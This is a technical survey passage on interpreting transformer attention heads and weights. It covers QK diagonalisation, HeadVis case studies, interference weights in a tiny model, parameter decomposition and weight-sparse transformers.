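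The evidence for superposition across attention heads is still indirect. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that it exists but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to see a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They also point out that a head can do unrelated jobs without superposition, because it has many output dimensions and can write each result in a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the results using that head's output alone, whereas a single neuron writes along only one direction, so other neurons must help to distinguish its meanings.

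### QK diagonalisation

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention maps and therefore can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues proposed QK diagonalisation to fill this gap. One encoder turns a head's query into features, another does the same for its keys, and each query feature interacts only with its own partner:

sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₘ gₘ(qᵢ) hₘ(kⱼ)

where gₘ and hₘ are the activations of the mth query feature and the mth key feature. Training adjusts the encoders to reproduce the head's attention map with as few active features as possible. This would replace a table of all possible feature pairs with a list of matched ones.

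SVD already provides such a list, with one pair for each dimension of the head. QK diagonalisation therefore improves on SVD only if far fewer pairs are active at once or the pairs are easier to interpret.

The first results were mixed. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match attention maps well with far fewer active features than the head width. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, however many other features there were. The induction features were usually interpretable, and some matched surnames or syllables rather than identical tokens. The training setup may be to blame, but the team suspected that features with only one query direction and one key direction are too simple, and turned to features with several of each. They asked readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting.

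Later work is less ambitious. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies low-dimensional parts of the query-key space for particular kinds of feature, such as semantic categories, and measures how much of the attention score they leave unexplained. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies when a few singular directions are enough to explain a head's preference for one token over another. In a toy model, a few were enough only when the relevant features were present. In the Pythia heads examined, the number of directions needed generally fell during training. These results, like Franco and colleagues' finding that most signals use one singular direction, suggest that singular directions sometimes align with features.

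### A head with three unrelated behaviours

HeadVis is a tool for viewing a head's attention maps, feature attributions and summary statistics over a large sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers can't repeat their measurements because the model's weights aren't public, but the team released the viewer and a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, an open model.

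One early head was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit, as from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs each form separate clusters for the three behaviours, and most of the examples Luger and colleagues viewed fit one of these behaviours.

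In the attributions for years, a feature for the three-digit ending interacts with a feature for the token "1". The model's tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into these two parts, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the attributions had revealed this limit. An attribution explains the score on one example, so even many correct explanations for years such as 1776 can fail to show where the behaviour stops.

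### A rule that holds in tests but only partly in text

One head in the middle layers mostly attends between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends less between things that belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, when one of the cities is actually in another. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the misplaced city than to any of the other four.

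The head's query and key matrices produce this behaviour. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query vector with the key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average country query and the average city key. A country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

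The average of +0.01 for the other countries is not a separate finding, because it follows from the negative value for the city's own country. Once the average query has been subtracted, the dot products between any one city's key and all the country queries must add up to zero. A strongly negative value for the city's own country therefore makes the average for the others slightly positive.

The head follows the rule only partly in natural text. Some examples don't involve places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, 87 percent of the head's attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to an unrelated word, "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied Zambia-related features from the name of a Zambian charity to that word. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to 8 percent, as the rule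 predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 27 percent, with most above "Zambia" but far below "Ivory", so mismatch explains only part of the original attention.

### Labels for whole heads

A label based on one task may not cover what a head does on others. The line-width head does two unrelated things elsewhere. Another Haiku head, which Kamath and colleagues had studied in multiple-choice questions, turned out to have a broader role. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, and none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The original label described only one case of this role. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single behaviour, unlike the line-width head, but they have examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test.

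Spectra have a related problem, because a QK matrix combines everything a head does. If three behaviours used entirely separate query and key directions, the matrix's singular values would be the three behaviours' singular values merged into one list. A high participation ratio, like those of most heads in O'Desky's survey, could therefore come from many simple behaviours or from one that needs many dimensions. Mixed functions may also explain why Li's correlations between spectra and behaviour are only moderate, since a previous-token score measures one behaviour and the spectrum reflects all of them. Negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of the QK matrix could not have identified the head that avoids a country's own cities, because nearly every head has them.

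### What weights add to features

Features alone don't show which differences a head ignores. For the head that finds content to repeat, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps close to it. They found features that mark relevant content in quite different settings. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, and some of the head's features never occur in the same text, so activations alone would give little reason to group them. Their closeness after the multiplication is the best evidence that the head treats them alike. The same test on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, found only other features for years.

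Virtual weights can also predict which features affect attention before anyone runs the model on a text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated scores between all pairs of features for heads in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected features that seemed to focus a query on a few targets or to attract attention from several queries. Removing a focusing feature typically changed attention from its position at least 43 times as much as removing a control feature of similar size at the same position. For features that attract attention, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

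The calculation treats each token as if it had only one feature, and its formula leaves out RoPE's rotation. Liu and Deng also tested each feature on the text that activates it most strongly. Their results show that the weights can be used to identify features that can redirect attention, but they don't show how often those features do so in ordinary text.

Weights can also distinguish features with similar activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and related contexts. When a model is asked the colour of grass, both are active on the same token of the question. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The virtual weights connect the first to features for naming colours and the second to features for colour codes in software.

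In a wider test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of similar-looking features and had to pick out the one in each group that affected the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activates each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. The connections came from virtual weights adjusted for how often two features are active together, because even a large virtual weight has no effect if the features never occur in the same text.

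## Which individual weights matter

Some virtual weights between interpretable units are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions, even when they are large. These are called interference weights. They arise because a transformer passes many computations through one narrow residual stream, where they can't all stay separate, so unrelated units end up connected. Interference weights make circuits hard to read from the weights, even with a good dictionary of features.

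### Why useless weights can be large

Suppose a model has to copy three signals to three outputs but has only two dimensions to carry them. It can place the three directions at 120 degrees to each other. The virtual weight from each signal to its own output is then 1, but the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so each signal also has a weight of −0.5 on each of the other two outputs. The task needs only the three weights of 1, so the other six are interference.

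The same thing happens on a larger scale. For N directions of length one in d dimensions, the average squared dot product between different directions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). With 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.06. If the directions are random, the largest of one unit's 4,095 overlaps is about 0.2, so a useful connection of strength 0.1 would be smaller than the largest useless one.

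Training exerts little pressure to remove many of these weights. A virtual weight has no effect on texts where its source is inactive. Even when the source is active, raising the logit of a very unlikely token hardly changes the output probabilities.

### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for interference in a transformer small enough to examine weight by weight. The model has one layer with four heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the neurons of its feed-forward network with 4,096 transcoder features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. Then they multiplied out the matrices between all tokens, positions, features and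 logits.

The result is six families of virtual weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens of the vocabulary and the 1,024 positions.

| Family | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through each head's OV matrix | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through each head's OV matrix | 83.9 million |
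| Inputs to inputs, through each head's QK matrix | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Over four fifths of them belong to the attention heads. The family of weights that goes through the OV matrices to the logits contains the same kind of token table researchers use to find copying heads.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

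Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w on the logit of token j, it is

½w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. Take a single position where s is 1. A weight of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. A weight of 3 on a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.00045, although it is three times as large.

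Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. For a weight on a logit, removal changes the loss at one position by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if token j really does come next. If token j never follows the source, the extra term never applies. Every positive weight on such a token is then harmful, because the logarithm is negative and the loss falls when the weight is gone. Every negative weight on it is helpful, however slightly.

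QK weights need another step, because a change to one attention score changes all the attention shares. Let A be a position's share of the attention, v what the head would write if it attended only there, and v̄ what it actually writes. Removing a weight that adds w to the position's score changes the head's output by

((r − 1)/r)(v − v̄), with r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−w)).

For A = 0.3 and w = 1, the output moves away from v by 0.23 times the difference between v and v̄. If v and v̄ are equal, the output doesn't change. An entry in the QK table can matter only where the OV matrix writes something different for that position than for the others the head attends to, so the QK matrices alone aren't enough to determine which entries matter.

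Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes much more compute to measure for weights that don't feed directly into the logits, so they estimated it for samples of weights, using a billion tokens. They needed that much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

### From "IN" to "utions"

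The training data includes some capitalised titles of scientific papers, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". It predicts "E" because its three main paths all give that token a fairly high score, although none ranks it first. The top-ranked token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward network.

The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction slightly worse every time "IN" occurs. The effect is small because the other paths keep "utions" improbable. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

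When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other tokens near the top were also plausible upper-case continuations. The example is convincing because it involves only tokens and logits, so a poor dictionary of features can't explain the strange weight.

### How well size predicts usefulness

A feature's largest weights sometimes reflect what it does. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, as expected, promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remain near the top.

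A third feature responds to line breaks inside blocks of repeated declarations in computer code. The attention heads signal the presence of code at both line breaks and other whitespace. The most effective direct weights are negative ones from the other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature off at those tokens. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions. They wrongly suggest that it depends on where a token is in the text, because position also reaches the feature through the attention heads and the two contributions almost cancel.

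Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight exceeded every harmful one by a factor of at least ten.

They also removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

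| Weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. Still, the 15 percent of weights left in the last row total about 50 million, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly as many as the original model has, seriously harmed the predictions.

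In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive mean helpfulness. This probably overstates how many are useful. A negative weight on a token that never comes next counts as helpful, so interference with random signs would count as helpful about half the time. Turner and colleagues also estimated that the most helpful 2.4 percent of weights provide 90 percent of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. Even 2.4 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a different effect.

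### Would other units give a sparser model?

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would leave many fewer weights, because helpfulness already measures a weight's value directly. They suspect that single tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, suppose 500 tokens that end words all raise the logits of 500 tokens that begin words. Writing this rule token by token takes 250,000 helpful weights. Using one unit for each group reduces this to 1,000 links between tokens and groups, plus a single weight between the groups. They haven't found such units for the whole model, so this is a conjecture.

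The model also differs from those that people use. It has no normalisation, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have changed how much interference it contains. It has only one layer, so it can't have an induction head that uses an earlier head's output. Each additional layer adds more paths to multiply out, and measuring how much every weight helps already takes too much computation in this tiny model. Some of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and each of the four heads probably has several functions.

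### Splitting parameters into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights by writing each weight matrix as a sum of components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one text. In the method's current form, each component is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. SVD also produces such a sum, but its directions must be orthogonal and don't depend on how the model uses them. A parameter decomposition can contain more components than the matrix has dimensions, so it can separate computations in superposition.

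The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components as large as the whole model, so it needed a lot of compute. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the rank-one pieces. It trains a separate network to estimate how important each component is at each token, then randomly weakens the unimportant ones to check that the output stays the same. Both methods were mainly for toy models. Researchers later used the stochastic method to identify induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

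A third version made it possible to decompose a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant components. An explanation passes only if the model tolerates every combination of such changes. Removing all the unimportant components together would be too easy a test, because if two components have opposite effects, removing both can leave the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

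The strict test also excludes a useless decomposition with a separate component for every training text. Each component might reproduce the right output alone, but the others would interfere when the adversary switched them on. Consistent with this, Bushnaq and colleagues found that giving the method up to eight times as many components hardly changed the number it used, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available.

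### Attention components that span several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, six heads per layer and rotary encoding. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 are needed at each token. They studied attention mainly in the second layer, where the decomposition uses 15 components for the queries, 48 for the keys, 226 for the values and 97 for the outputs.

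Every pair of a query component and a key component adds one term to a head's attention score:

(xᵢ·v_q)(u_qᵀ R u_k)(v_k·xⱼ)

Here v_q and v_k are the directions that the two components read, u_q and u_k are the parts they write into that head's queries and keys, and R is RoPE's rotation for the distance between the tokens. Since u_q and u_k can differ between heads, the same pair of components can produce different attention in each head.

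One pair of query and key components accounts for most attention to recent tokens. The query component is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key component on 99.8 percent. In several heads, the pair's contribution is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. It is strongest in a head that places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had it. Removing any other query component made no visible difference.

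The result resembles Barbero and colleagues' construction of a previous-token head. If both components are nearly always active, they carry little information about the words, and RoPE's rotation makes attention depend on distance. The heads seem to use this shared pattern to collect different information, since their OV matrices read from directions that overlap about as little as random ones would.

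Other pairs depend on the text. The same query component combines with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and the heads attend to these boundaries at different distances. A second query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with one key component for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", mostly in a single head. The match is imprecise, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

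Bushnaq and colleagues removed a component and saw the effect in several heads, which is better evidence for computations shared between heads than the autoencoder results described earlier. The fact that a component's weights are spread over several heads is weaker evidence, because the method defines components across a whole layer. The pair for recent tokens is also a difficult case for the method. In the LessWrong discussion *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant points out that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position.

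If the 15 query components fully accounted for this layer's queries, each head's QK matrix would need a rank of at most 15, although its shape allows 128. Much of the matrix's spectrum would then describe directions that hardly affect predictions. But the decomposition isn't accurate enough to establish this. When only the important components are active, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level it had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute.

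The adversary also succeeds if it searches long enough for a damaging combination. After 20 search steps, the output's KL divergence from the original, a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ, is 0.83 nats. After 320 steps, it is 40 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because an adversary can combine many tiny amounts of interference into a large effect, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

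### Decomposing only what a task needs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen texts, because decomposing a whole model takes a great deal of computation. One extra component per matrix absorbs everything else. The method also trains on ordinary text so that the components for the chosen texts are less likely to interfere elsewhere. For CSS, the language that defines the appearance of web pages, it needed about 7 percent as much computation as fully decomposing the same four-layer model.

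In a smaller test, Vigouroux and Sharkey used two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds found components that read very similar directions, but the directions that the query and key components write agreed less well. They suggest that the decomposed queries and keys can rotate together and still match each other, the same freedom that makes a head's internal coordinates arbitrary. The training procedure should prevent this by mixing decomposed queries with original keys, but apparently doesn't prevent it completely.

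Vigouroux and Sharkey then edited a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. In the value matrix of one attention layer, they had found one component specific to "numpy" and another specific to "pandas", both of which copy information from the library's name to the word "as". They swapped the directions the two components write to, with some rescaling, and left the directions the components read from unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for another reason.

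The successful exchange is strong evidence that the components carry these two associations, because the decomposition was not trained to make such exchanges work. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only one other pair, in a feed-forward network, and that exchange worked too. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

A decomposition can also miss mechanisms that duplicate each other. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer with two attention layers, either of which could copy a number without the other. The method needs only one of the duplicate mechanisms to reproduce the output, and it missed many of the attention components. The same problem could hide GPT-2 small's backup name movers. The CSS decomposition showed preliminary signs of missing components, but the one for the two import lines did not.

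### Training with most weights set to zero

Researchers can train a model with far fewer connections instead of analyzing a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

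Requiring most weights to be zero gives individual weights a meaning they lack in ordinary models. Changing the basis of a head's queries and keys doesn't change its attention scores, but it would make most of the zeros nonzero. A sparse head's coordinates can therefore be reordered and rescaled, but there are few other ways to change them and keep the head sparse.

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same overall loss by writing 20 simple tasks and searching for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They froze everything outside a circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense model. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

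One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys and the second's in its values. Every final token has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This uses one query-key dimension, one value dimension and nine connections. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably have other uses.

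Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends almost evenly to the text so far, which averages a signal for opening brackets, and a second head uses an attention sink as a threshold. The average shrinks as the list grows, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

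A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and it works much like an induction circuit. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its initial value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that copy and retrieves the type.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models to reach the ability of the best dense ones. They have also trained sparse models to match the internal activations of existing dense models, and have had preliminary success transferring simple edits between the two.

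A small circuit may also solve a task differently from the model that contains it. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation, despite being small and interpretable. This can happen because the search selects circuits that do the task with few parts, whether or not they do it the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues say that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their correct prediction about long lists is stronger evidence of faithfulness, since they tested it on the complete model.

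### Describing one weight at a time

If sparse training separates computations well enough, a single weight might have a describable role across all texts, not just in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this with an automated procedure:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
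2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to identify such places.
3. Restore the weight only where a function applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Restore it only where the function doesn't apply, and measure again.

A description passes if the third step reverses at least 75 percent of the rise in loss and the fourth reverses at most 25 percent. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, restoring it in the described places must reduce that rise to 0.0001 or less. The function may apply to no more than half of all tokens, so a description can't pass just because it is broad.

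The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test requires a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

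The paper's abstract states that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but this range matches none of the columns in its results table. The strictest test gives 15.0 and 9.6 percent. Sparse models still have a much higher share of such weights than dense ones, and the relative gap is widest in the strictest test. Weights with larger effects were more often interpretable, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

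Dense models may still have interpretable structure despite their low rates. A single weight in these models usually links a neuron to an arbitrary coordinate of the residual stream, so we have little reason to expect it to have a describable role. Its effect on the loss is also usually smaller and therefore harder to measure.

The sparse models' rates depend on which tokens a description can refer to. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the function had access only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function also had access to the previous eight tokens. The choice of language model can change the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but it doesn't change the order of the four models.

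Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes. They sampled only from feed-forward networks. They show one attention weight as an example, but no one has yet measured what share of the entries in a sparse model's query, key, value and output matrices would pass the same test.
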